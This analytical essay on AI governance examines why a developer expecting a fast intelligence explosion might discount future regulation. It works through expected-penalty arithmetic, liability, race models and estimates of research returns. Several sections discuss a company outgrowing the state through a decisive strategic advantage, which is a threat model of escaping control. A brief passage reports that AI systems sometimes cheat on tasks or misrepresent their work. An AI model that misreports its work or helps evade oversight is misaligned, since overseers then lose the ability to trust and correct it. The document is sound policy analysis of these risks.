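# Why an AI developer that expects to outgrow the state might ignore future regulation

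## The argument and the terms it uses

Discounting future regulation means giving a future rule less weight in today's decisions because nobody may be able to enforce it. Any company might do this if it expected its government to collapse. The reason is different in artificial intelligence (AI), where some people in and around the leading developers expect the technology to improve so fast that the company in front could become more powerful than the state that regulates it. A company that expects this has less reason than a carmaker or a drug company to worry about a law that is still some years away.

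A developer that has just trained a new model could spend three months testing it for dangerous behaviour before putting it to work. No law requires the tests, but a later law or a court might punish the developer for skipping them. The developer would have to pay for salaries and computing time, and it may also lose its lead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, noted that developers give up more by being cautious when being first is worth a lot. They added that it is not always worth much, since latecomers can learn from the front-runner and know better what the rules will be. Whether the developer runs the tests depends partly on how seriously it takes the possibility of future punishment.

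### How a rule restrains a company before it exists

New criminal statutes mostly cannot punish a developer for what it does now, and the US constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Civil courts, though, routinely judge past conduct. If the untested model later does harm and the victims sue for negligence, the court will ask whether the developer took reasonable care when it chose not to test. Courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. If most developers already ran such tests, skipping them could count against the company even though no statute had required them. In some cases the developer may face strict liability, which means paying for the harm however careful it was, and the tests are then worth running because they make the harm less likely.

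Licensing also puts pressure on the developer. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on governments to prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear. A developer that expects such a regime has a reason to test now and keep the records, because a regulator may ask for them before letting it continue. Losing permission to operate could harm it far more than a fine. Executives may also have a personal stake. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes holding them personally liable, arguing that lawsuits take years and are likely to end in fines that make no difference to companies of this size.

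The legal scholar Gabriel Weil said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that in theory the prospect of liability should make a company take the right amount of precaution, though he did not think that the present law of civil wrongs achieves this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the idealised setting in which scholars prove that companies choose an efficient level of care, the level at which a further precaution would cost as much as it is worth to society. One of its assumptions, which a developer that expects to outgrow the state doubts, is that the courts work properly, with the full force of liability behind them.

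It also matters whether a company expects to keep dealing with the same customers and regulators. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They also argued that a company takes these pressures into account if it looks far enough ahead and expects to meet the same customers and regulators repeatedly. A developer that expects to be out of the regulator's reach in five years does not expect such repeated dealings.

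### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its classic treatment in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Bostrom modelled its speed as a ratio:

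rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise steeply once the AI itself supplied most of it, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Grace laid the argument out step by step and did not think it held.

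People now use "fast" more loosely. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, uses it for the view that AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months of automating AI research. On the view Cotra calls slow, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. A fast takeoff in the current sense therefore lasts months or less, and even a slow one could finish before a bill that takes two years to pass and a lawsuit that takes another four are over.

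An intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, could make a takeoff fast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as years of advances squeezed into months or less. In the version that concerns them most, AI systems take over more and more of the research, acting as a larger and faster workforce. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

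Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. When *r* is below 1, this difficulty outweighs the growth of the research workforce and progress slows. When *r* is exactly 1, the pace holds steady, and when it is above 1, the growth of the workforce outweighs the difficulty and progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. If that speed lasted, AI research would advance as much during a three-year lawsuit as it would in thirty years at today's pace.

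Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else, including states. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may take much more than the ability to threaten it with destruction, since the holder may also have to be safe from attack. It adds that what counts as a decisive advantage changes over time, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today.

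### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A future rule restrains a developer today only if someone will be able to enforce it when the time comes.
2. A fast takeoff may come before enforcement does.
3. After a fast takeoff, the leading developer may be stronger than the state that would have to enforce the rule.
4. The developer believes this, and thinks that it may be the one in the lead.
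5. So the developer gives the rule little weight today.

Askell and colleagues published an early form of the argument in 2019. They wrote that if AI progress came in a sudden leap, liability would work only for accidents short of catastrophe, and only if the legal system could keep up with the technology and "enforce judgments against companies". They thought rapid progress without a leap might have the same effect, and concluded that safeguards applied in advance, such as international oversight, might do more than lawsuits afterwards. Their argument was about what the law would be able to do, but adding the developer's own forecast that it will outgrow the state turns it into a claim about how the developer behaves now, years before anyone tests the state's power to enforce its laws.

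The opening premise is too strong. People follow rules for reasons other than fear of punishment, and Askell and colleagues stressed that companies consist of people who care how their products affect others. Customers may also insist on the tests. A safer premise is that the threat of punishment is one of several motives, and that it adds less to the developer's other motives as enforcement becomes less likely. "Little weight" therefore need not mean no weight.

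The timing of a takeoff is disputed. Chan and colleagues think that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, but they also list things that could slow or prevent the explosion, including a shortage of computing power for experiments and training runs that take three months or more. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes a related objection. Fast-takeoff stories usually involve the AI inventing things in the physical world, where many hypotheses can fit the same observations. Testing them requires experiments with special apparatus, which take time however clever the experimenter is. This objection is stronger against a sudden arrival of new weapons or factories than against rapid progress in software, where a test can finish in minutes. A developer might get out of a regulator's reach with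 software alone.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, thinks a company could become stronger than a state if AI takeoff is fast, because a lead of a few months could then become a vast gap in capability and leave the police and the army dependent on the leading company's AI. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that a gradual takeoff might be enough, but grants that the Industrial Revolution always had several leading nations, which kept one another in check.

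History offers less support for a developer taking control than for a state doing so. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) joined a discussion of whether the first atomic bombs could have won the United States control of the world. She replied that even if they could, no small group within the project could easily have done the same. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same thread that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's. He made an exception for very fast and unexpected jumps in capability, which believers in fast takeoff predict.

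Experts are far from agreeing on this point. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever first builds vastly superhuman AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. It contrasts this with a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing balance of power. A third group expects humanity to lose control of the AI. A developer in this group might also expect never to pay a fine, but only because neither it nor the government would still be in control.

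A rule fails if the developer can escape that one rule, so the argument does not require world domination. It depends on the state's retained authority, meaning its ability to make the developer obey a rule when the time comes to enforce it. A government could lose this authority over one company while keeping its army, its tax revenue and its control over everyone else. Askell and colleagues similarly wrote that their concerns apply even to an advantage that is extreme but not decisive.

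### A state's power, its will and the size of its fines

A developer might also ignore future rules for other reasons, and these can look the same from the outside. The most common is that it expects the government to be able to act but choose not to. The developer may expect lobbying to defeat the bill, or expect a government that wants growth not to enforce the law. It may also count on a bailout, which Trout lists among the things that weaken a company's incentive to take care.

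In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development "should they want to do so". Barnett assumes they will want to and examines only whether they can. Barnett also sorts the ways governments could lose this ability by how easily they could recover it. The list classes the political influence of AI companies as reversible, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, including one able to automate AI research, as almost impossible to reverse. A reluctant parliament may change its mind after an election or an accident, but this may not help if the state has already lost the power to enforce regulation.

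A government may seem unwilling to regulate when the cause is the developer's power. Chan and colleagues mention that people with privileged access to the best AI systems could use them for targeted persuasion of key decision-makers, who might then decide not to act.

A developer may also ignore a rule for financial reasons. It may expect the state to enforce the rule in full and still find the fine cheaper than three months of delay. Or it may be judgment-proof, meaning that a court's award cannot be collected from it, usually because its assets are too small. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that once the damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm is even larger. The remedies under discussion include punitive damages, compulsory insurance and personal liability for executives. Each could help when a penalty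 is too small or the company cannot pay it. None does much about a developer that expects to be able to refuse, because someone still has to collect the damages or arrest the executive.

### Beliefs and facts

The claims about the timing of a takeoff and the strength of the leading developer may both be false, but the developer's conduct depends on whether it believes them. If no takeoff ever comes and the state stays as strong as it is now, a developer that expected otherwise will still have skipped its three months of tests. If a fast takeoff is two years away but nobody at the company expects it, the company will fear the future law as any other firm would, and will probably run the tests.

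So the disputes over experiments and research returns matter for what eventually happens, but they do not settle whether developers discount future rules today. That takes evidence about what developers think, which is easy to over-read. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which warns that an intelligence explosion could severely erode checks on power. Their co-authorship shows that they take the possibility seriously, but not that either expects his own company to escape the law, or would want it to. A founder, a board and a safety team may also hold quite different forecasts, and the one that matters is held by whoever decides about the tests.

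The developer does not have to be certain that it will outgrow the state. If it sees a one-in-ten chance of doing so before a rule takes effect, it has a reason to discount the rule slightly, and at nine in ten it has a reason to mostly ignore it.

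## What the chance of outgrowing the state does to an expected penalty

Simple arithmetic shows how far a developer should discount a future rule when it has some chance of outgrowing the state. It starts from the economist Gary Becker's model of deterrence, which dates from 1968 and appears in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to get more out of it than from spending the same time and money on something else. If Y is what the offender gains, F the penalty expressed in money and p the chance of conviction, the offence is worth

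p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. An offender who is indifferent to risk cares only about averages, and for such a person this comes to Y − p × F. The amount p × F is the expected penalty.

Becker took it for granted that the state would still be there to punish. To drop that assumption, let s be the developer's own estimate of the chance that the state retains its authority when the penalty falls due, and let p be the chance of punishment if it does. The expected penalty becomes

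p × s × F

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer is deciding whether to spend three months testing its new model. If it skips the tests and the state keeps its authority, it has a 30% chance of receiving a $10 billion penalty. Running the tests removes that risk. The expected penalty for skipping them is $3 billion if the state is certain to keep its authority, $2.4 billion if the probability that it does, s, is 0.8, and $0.6 billion if s is 0.2. If the tests cost $1 billion, the developer will run them in the first two cases and skip them in the third, because the expected penalty is less than the cost of testing when s is below one third.

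A modest belief in outgrowing the state therefore weakens deterrence only modestly. It changes the decision of a developer that would otherwise have found it barely worth complying, such as one whose tests would cost $2.5 billion. Ordinary discounting of the future can weaken deterrence as much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that AI companies discount the future at 3% a year. At that rate, a penalty about seven and a half years away loses a fifth of its weight, but few people would call a law useless because a case under it might take that long.

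In Becker's model, one remedy is to raise the fine. An offender who is indifferent to risk responds only to the expected fine, so a fine of $12.5 billion makes up for s = 0.8 and one of $50 billion makes up for s = 0.2, but no fine makes up for s = 0. Becker also mentioned that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, so a higher F may lower p. He showed that offenders who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, and cited American data on seven serious crimes, including burglary and car theft, that fit this pattern. Those data may not apply to company boards, but if the people who run AI companies also like risk, a 20% chance of escaping the fine weakens deterrence by more than a 20% cut in the fine would.

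### Strict laws and lost authority may come together

The $2.4 billion figure is based on assuming that the state is equally likely to lose its authority whether or not it passes a strict AI law. This is doubtful because a parliament is most likely to pass such a law in futures where AI has become alarming, and a company is most likely to outgrow the state in those same futures.

Suppose the developer sees a 40% chance of dramatic progress and a 20% chance that a company will overtake the state. Suppose too that a strict law passes if and only if progress is dramatic, and that overtaking happens only in those futures. Out of a hundred possible futures, forty then contain the law, and in twenty of those forty the state can no longer enforce it. So s is 0.5 in the futures with the law, although the developer would put it at 0.8 across all futures. Once the law exists, the expected penalty is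 $1.5 billion instead of $2.4 billion.

Today the developer faces a 20% chance that the law will pass and the state will be able to enforce it, so the expected penalty is 20% of $3 billion, or $0.6 billion. Overlooking the connection and multiplying 40% by 0.8 and then by $3 billion would give $0.96 billion, which is 60% too high. It makes no difference to the developer whether the state passes the law and then cannot enforce it, or loses its power before parliament votes.

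The connection could also be weaker than this. An accident with a fairly ordinary system might lead to a strict law long before any company is as powerful as the state, and a strict law might itself slow developers down and keep the state more powerful than they are. Either would push s back up.

Lawsuits have the same weakness, because the largest harms are the most likely to leave courts unable to act. Weil notes that spreading liability over more parties does little good if nobody is alive to sue or the legal system has stopped functioning. In a post for LawAI, a legal think tank, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that a court can still deal with and that point to a much larger danger. This approach has trouble with dangers that give no such warning. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that such damages would be unprecedented, might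 violate the US constitution's guarantee of due process, and would give companies only a vague idea of what to do differently.

### The value of winning

So far, the developer's only gain from skipping the tests has been the money it saves. But it may also be in a race. Suppose the winner gets $5 trillion and skipping the tests raises the developer's chance of winning by one percentage point. That increase is worth $50 billion, while the expected penalty is $3 billion even if the state is certain to keep its authority. With a fine this small, the developer would skip the tests if doing so raised its chance of winning by more than 0.06 percentage points.

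To deter it, the expected penalty has to exceed $50 billion. With p still at 0.3, the fine itself must exceed about $167 billion at s = 1, $208 billion at s = 0.8 and $833 billion at s = 0.2.

A three-month delay may lower a company's chance of winning by more than one percentage point. Gan models the race as a contest in which each month of head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8%, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. Three companies that arrive together each have a one-in-three chance. By the same formula, if one arrives three months after the other two, its chance falls by 4.8 percentage points, to 28.5%. The fines would then have to be nearly five times as large.

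| Chance that the state keeps its authority (s) | Fine needed if skipping the tests adds 1 point | Fine needed if it adds 4.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $167 billion | $800 billion |
| 0.8 | $208 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 0.2 | $833 billion | $4,000 billion |

The gain from moving faster can therefore outweigh a fine even if the state keeps full authority. In the original example, a fall in s from 1 to 0.2 cuts the expected penalty by $2.4 billion, far less than the $50 billion the developer hopes to gain. The chance of outgrowing the state starts to affect the decision when the fine would otherwise be large enough to deter the developer. A fine of $200 billion gives an expected penalty of $60 billion at s = 1, which exceeds the gain, but at s = 0.8 the expected penalty drops to $48 billion and no longer does.

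The $5 trillion should represent the gap between winning and losing, since a company that comes second may still do very well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes this gap in its model of a two-player race, where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the players have little reason to hurry if W is small.

A state that keeps its authority can also take back part of the prize, through taxes or by breaking up the winner. Suppose it would take 90%. If the state is certain to keep its authority, the extra percentage point is worth only $5 billion, and a fine of about $17 billion is enough. But a developer that outgrows the state keeps the whole prize. At s = 0.8, the developer expects to keep 28% of the prize, and the necessary fine rises to about $58 billion. At s = 0.2, it rises to $683 billion. Even a 20% chance of outgrowing the state more than triples the necessary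 fine, because the developer might escape the tax as well as the fine. The belief therefore weakens deterrence most when the government relies on taxing or confiscating the winnings to reduce the incentive to race.

### Racing without a regulator

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a model with no regulator or penalty to show how far competition alone can push companies towards carelessness. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of precautions q, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − q finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability q and otherwise ends in disaster.

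Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all n teams take the same precautions. Each then wins one time in n. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth q × e to it, so it gains ε × q × e/μ. In return it accepts an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, at

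q = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams take half of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity makes two teams completely safe, while five still run a 60% risk. Knowledge makes things worse. In the two-team race with e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability.

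Suppose we add a fine to this model. A team that drops all its precautions faces an expected fine of g, a team that drops some pays in proportion, and losers pay as well as winners. The teams then settle at q = (μ/e) × (1/n + g). In the two-team race, g must be 0.5, or half the value of a successful project, to restore complete safety. If the teams think the state has an 80% chance of keeping its authority, they treat a fine of 0.5 as only 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 10%. If they think it has a 20% chance, the chance of disaster is 40%, not far below the 50% with no fine.

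Gan tries to measure how much of the companies' hurry comes from the prize. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between making AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Slower progress gives safety research time to catch up, but each company wants to arrive first and counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. If all three race, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 12% if the prize no longer depends on speed, and to 6% under a common speed limit.

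Removing the contest for the prize accounts for nearly all of the improvement only if that step comes first. If the companies first have to count all of the danger they create, removing the contest accounts for 39%, and the average over both orders is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average drops to 44%. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research. The model therefore shows that a prize could explain a race of that speed, but not that real companies are racing for that reason.

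Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Becker's terms F is zero, so the expected penalty is zero whether or not the state keeps its authority. One company's restraint also helps little in the model. If one of the three companies slows to the speed that a common rule would set, the others slow only a little, and risk falls by 27% of the amount it would fall under the common rule.

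Companies may still hold back because a disaster would destroy their profits too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-maximising companies that can speed up or pause at any time and can watch each other do it. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, simple all-out racing is no longer stable, and the companies can restrain each other without a government. In between, either can happen. Restraint is harder when companies can temporarily hide what they have built, because a company that cheats can then build a longer lead before its rival responds.

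The invented example can include the same motive. A developer with a 25% chance of winning $5 trillion has a stake worth $1.25 trillion. If skipping the tests raised the chance of a ruinous disaster by four percentage points, the developer would lose $50 billion on average, which would cancel its gain from speed. Here the developer's opinion of the danger matters far more than its opinion of the state, and a developer that thinks its model is harmless has no such reason to wait.

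### When a rival wins

Four rivals who each give themselves a 40% chance of winning cannot all be right, because their chances add up to 160%. If they are evenly matched, each has a 25% chance. An outsider might conclude that most of them are discounting future rules for no good reason, since most of them will lose and the state will still be there to fine them.

This holds only if the state keeps its authority over the losers. Suppose the winner outgrows the state half the time. A developer that gives itself a 40% chance of winning, and considers only its own escape, calculates s = 0.8. With the more realistic 25%, it would get 0.875, so its overconfidence makes little difference. But if any of the four developers winning can end the state's power to punish everyone, then s is 0.5 for all of them. Even a developer that is sure it will lose can then expect that it might never pay the fine.

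If a rival outgrows the state, a developer that loses to it would escape the fine but would also have no court to protect its property from the winner. This gives the developer a reason to want the state to stay strong, and perhaps to support rules that bind everyone. But it still has no reason to fear the fine in that future, and it may become more anxious not to lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that worry about a rival gaining a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners.

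In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices, and their attitude to risk alone did not explain what they chose. The experiment was a simplified game, so it supports the idea that competition changes how people treat a risk, but it does not show how large the effect would be in a company with lawyers and a board.

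A developer that loses the race may also escape the penalty because, if it borrowed heavily to compete, it may be bankrupt by the time the court rules against it.

### Too poor to pay or too strong to pay

Economists have studied judgment-proof offenders for decades. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 in assets who treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

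This caps the effective fine in the invented example. If the developer is worth $100 billion, a fine of $167 billion deters it no more than one of $100 billion. Even with s = 1, the expected penalty cannot exceed $30 billion, which is less than the $50 billion prize. Trout asks whether leading AI companies could pay damages of about $20 billion, a sum that insurers could feasibly cover in large part. That is a sensible test for many accidents, but $20 billion is far less than the fine needed to outweigh a prize of this size.

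Outgrowing the state differs from being poor. A poor company still fears any fine it can afford, whereas a low s reduces every expected fine by the same proportion, however small the fine. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, complain that scholars have used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" interchangeably, and propose to distinguish the defendant who cannot pay from the one whom nobody catches. A developer that has outgrown the state is closer to the disappearing defendant because no court can make it pay, even though everyone knows where it is.

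One remedy Shavell considers is to let only companies with a minimum level of assets engage in a dangerous activity, which makes it more likely that they can pay. But in AI, this would also reserve the field for the richest companies, which are the most likely to outgrow the state. Compulsory insurance has the advantage that the company pays the premiums while the state is still strong.

For a harm of one fixed size, though, being too poor to pay and possibly outgrowing the state have the same effect on a company that cares only about its average penalty. In Shavell's model, a company with assets worth 80% of the possible harm expects to pay 80% of what it should. So does a company that can pay in full but sees a 20% chance of outgrowing the state. Shavell's results about how much care poor companies take therefore also apply to companies that might outgrow the state.

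Shavell found that companies whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm take too little care under strict liability but still take full care under a negligence rule. Suppose, in another invented case, that tests costing $0.9 billion cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 30% to 20%, and that the victims always sue. Under strict liability, the tests reduce the developer's expected damages from $3 billion to $2 billion, so it stops running them once s, the chance that the state can still enforce the law, falls below 0.9. Under negligence, a developer that ran the tests owes nothing, so they save it the full $3 billion, and it keeps running them until s falls below 0.3. A law that fully protects careful companies from liability can therefore give them a reason to take care even when there is considerable doubt about the state's future power. This advantage depends on whether a court can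 later tell if the developer was careful.

### Fines when the regulator cannot see what the developer believes

If the regulator knew s, it could try to set the fine accordingly. To produce an expected penalty of $60 billion in the invented example, it would threaten a developer that fully trusts in the state's power (s = 1) with a $200 billion fine, and one with s = 0.2 with a $1 trillion fine. But s is a private belief, and a developer would claim a high s if that lowered its fine.

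Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model a closely related problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A single developer has an AI product that may harm people who never bought it. In the first period, the developer can release the product to everyone or test it on a smaller group, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second, it decides whether to sell the product widely or withdraw it. The developer expects less harm than society does.

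Economists' standard remedy for a company's harm to third parties is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the company for the damage. If the developer and society agree about the risks, a tax equal to the actual damage leads the developer to make the choices that are best for society. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects a lower tax than society does and releases too much. A developer that is certain its product is harmless will always release it, because it expects a tax of zero.

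The regulator could charge for the expected damage in advance and add a correction for the developer's optimism. But it would have to know how optimistic the developer is, and developers would understate their optimism to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues show that when these beliefs are private, a flat tax per licence generally cannot produce the best outcome. It can still stop a harmful release in the second period by taking all the revenue. In the first period, the tax has to be set for the average developer, so the trial is too large for some developers and too small for others.

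Direct rules do better in the model. The regulator limits the size of the trial and then approves the product or orders its withdrawal, depending on the results. This gives the best outcome whatever the developer privately believes, even when the developer cannot pay for all the damage it might cause.

Believing that it may outgrow the state lowers a developer's expected penalty in the same way as optimism about harm. A developer that sees a 20% chance that the state will still be able to collect (s = 0.2) expects to pay a fifth of any tax on future damage, as if it thought the damage would be a fifth as large. This strengthens the case for direct rules, because a limit on the trial applies immediately and does not require anyone to guess s. But the model assumes that the developer obeys the regulator in both periods. A developer that has outgrown the state by the second period can ignore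 an order to withdraw the product as easily as a fine.

The model leaves out another way of avoiding the rules. It assumes that all harm comes from licences the developer sells, and both the taxes and the limits apply to those sales. A developer that uses an untested AI model in its own research sells no licences, so it would owe no tax and need no approval.

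## How a lead in AI could put a company beyond a regulator's reach

A developer could start to move beyond the state's reach by using its own AI for research. If AI systems took over AI research, progress would speed up. A company that had been a few months ahead of its rivals would become far more capable than they are, and eventually stronger than the state in some important respect. Any of these steps could fail, and the later ones also depend on things the company does not control, such as the supply of chips and what its government does in the meantime.

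### How AI research could speed up

AI already does much of the work at some developers. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI systems wrote a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues nevertheless suggest, based on a tentative extrapolation, that by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that last months.

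They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the second number is wrong by a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than today's systems. It also counts all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, so a company that wanted the whole workforce would have to stop serving its customers.

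Millions of researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate one another's work and run out of easy discoveries. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure whether progress speeds up anyway. Let A be the quality of the company's AI software and E the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues assume that the software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

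where λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software amounts to more researchers or better ones, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It keeps rising if λ is larger than β, and since *r* is λ divided by β, that is the same as *r* being above 1.

The central estimates of *r*, from 1.2 to 1.9, come from historical data that Ho and Whitfill collected on three subfields of AI. Across the three, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore makes progress about 31% faster (2^0.39 is 1.31), and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues put the first doubling at 4.5 months, so the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Nine doublings take about 17 months, which gives the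 tenfold speed-up within a year and a half, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The doubling times never add up to more than about 19 months, however many there are, so the formula implies infinite progress by then. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. The formula is at best a guide to the early part of an explosion.

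The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. Their 90% credible intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last is entirely above 1. *r* could be lower for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because the data come from years when computing power grew quickly, and some software improvements help mainly when a company has a lot of it. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out the improvements that developers make to a model after its main training.

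Developers also need chips to run experiments that test new ideas, and this could stop the explosion. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone cannot set off an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether experiments do have to grow this way. Training data may also run short, since the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting a model make its own attempts and learn from the ones that work. AI research offers similarly quick feedback, but a model learning biology may have to wait for laboratory results.

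Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of improvement that *r* combines. AI can learn research tasks that only people could do before, or it can do the tasks it already knows with less computing power. If it only becomes more efficient, the remaining human tasks slow down the rest. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more of them. Progress accelerates only if the returns on both are above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07, barely enough, for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurs in none of the slowest fifth of simulations and in 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the real rate differ by a factor of ten.

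The 49% figure doesn't account for any shortage of computing power for training and experiments, so it may be too high. But it also assumes a fixed number of chips, while companies keep buying more. A developer that plans for an intelligence explosion is relying on something that could easily not happen, though the evidence for ruling one out is no better.

### From a few months' lead to a large gap

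Cotra says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that their products are fairly interchangeable. She expects a lead of a few months to matter much more during an intelligence explosion.

Chan and colleagues' arithmetic shows how much a leader's advantage can grow as software progress speeds up, even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, a little over three months later. At today's pace, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the rival's. By the time the leader has doubled the quality of its software nine times, the rival has done so only five times, so the leader's software is sixteen times as good.

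The model of two rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) has the same feature. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that distance takes about 15 months and the second about three, so a follower three months behind on the same path would be only halfway when the leader finished. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario, so the model illustrates Cotra's argument but doesn't add evidence for it.

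The main objection is that such a lead would not last, because the follower can copy the leader. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how quickly capabilities spread. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The lag is longer for hacking, which would be more useful than most skills to a company trying to resist a state. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the leading open-weight model scores about as well as the best closed models did half a year or so earlier.

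All these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their real lead may be longer.

Cotra's argument starts from a lead of only a few months, so short lags do not refute it. The objection works only if copying gets faster as the gap widens. It does in Gan's model, where the follower closes about a tenth of the gap each month by copying. A follower that starts six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from copying, and would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped completely.

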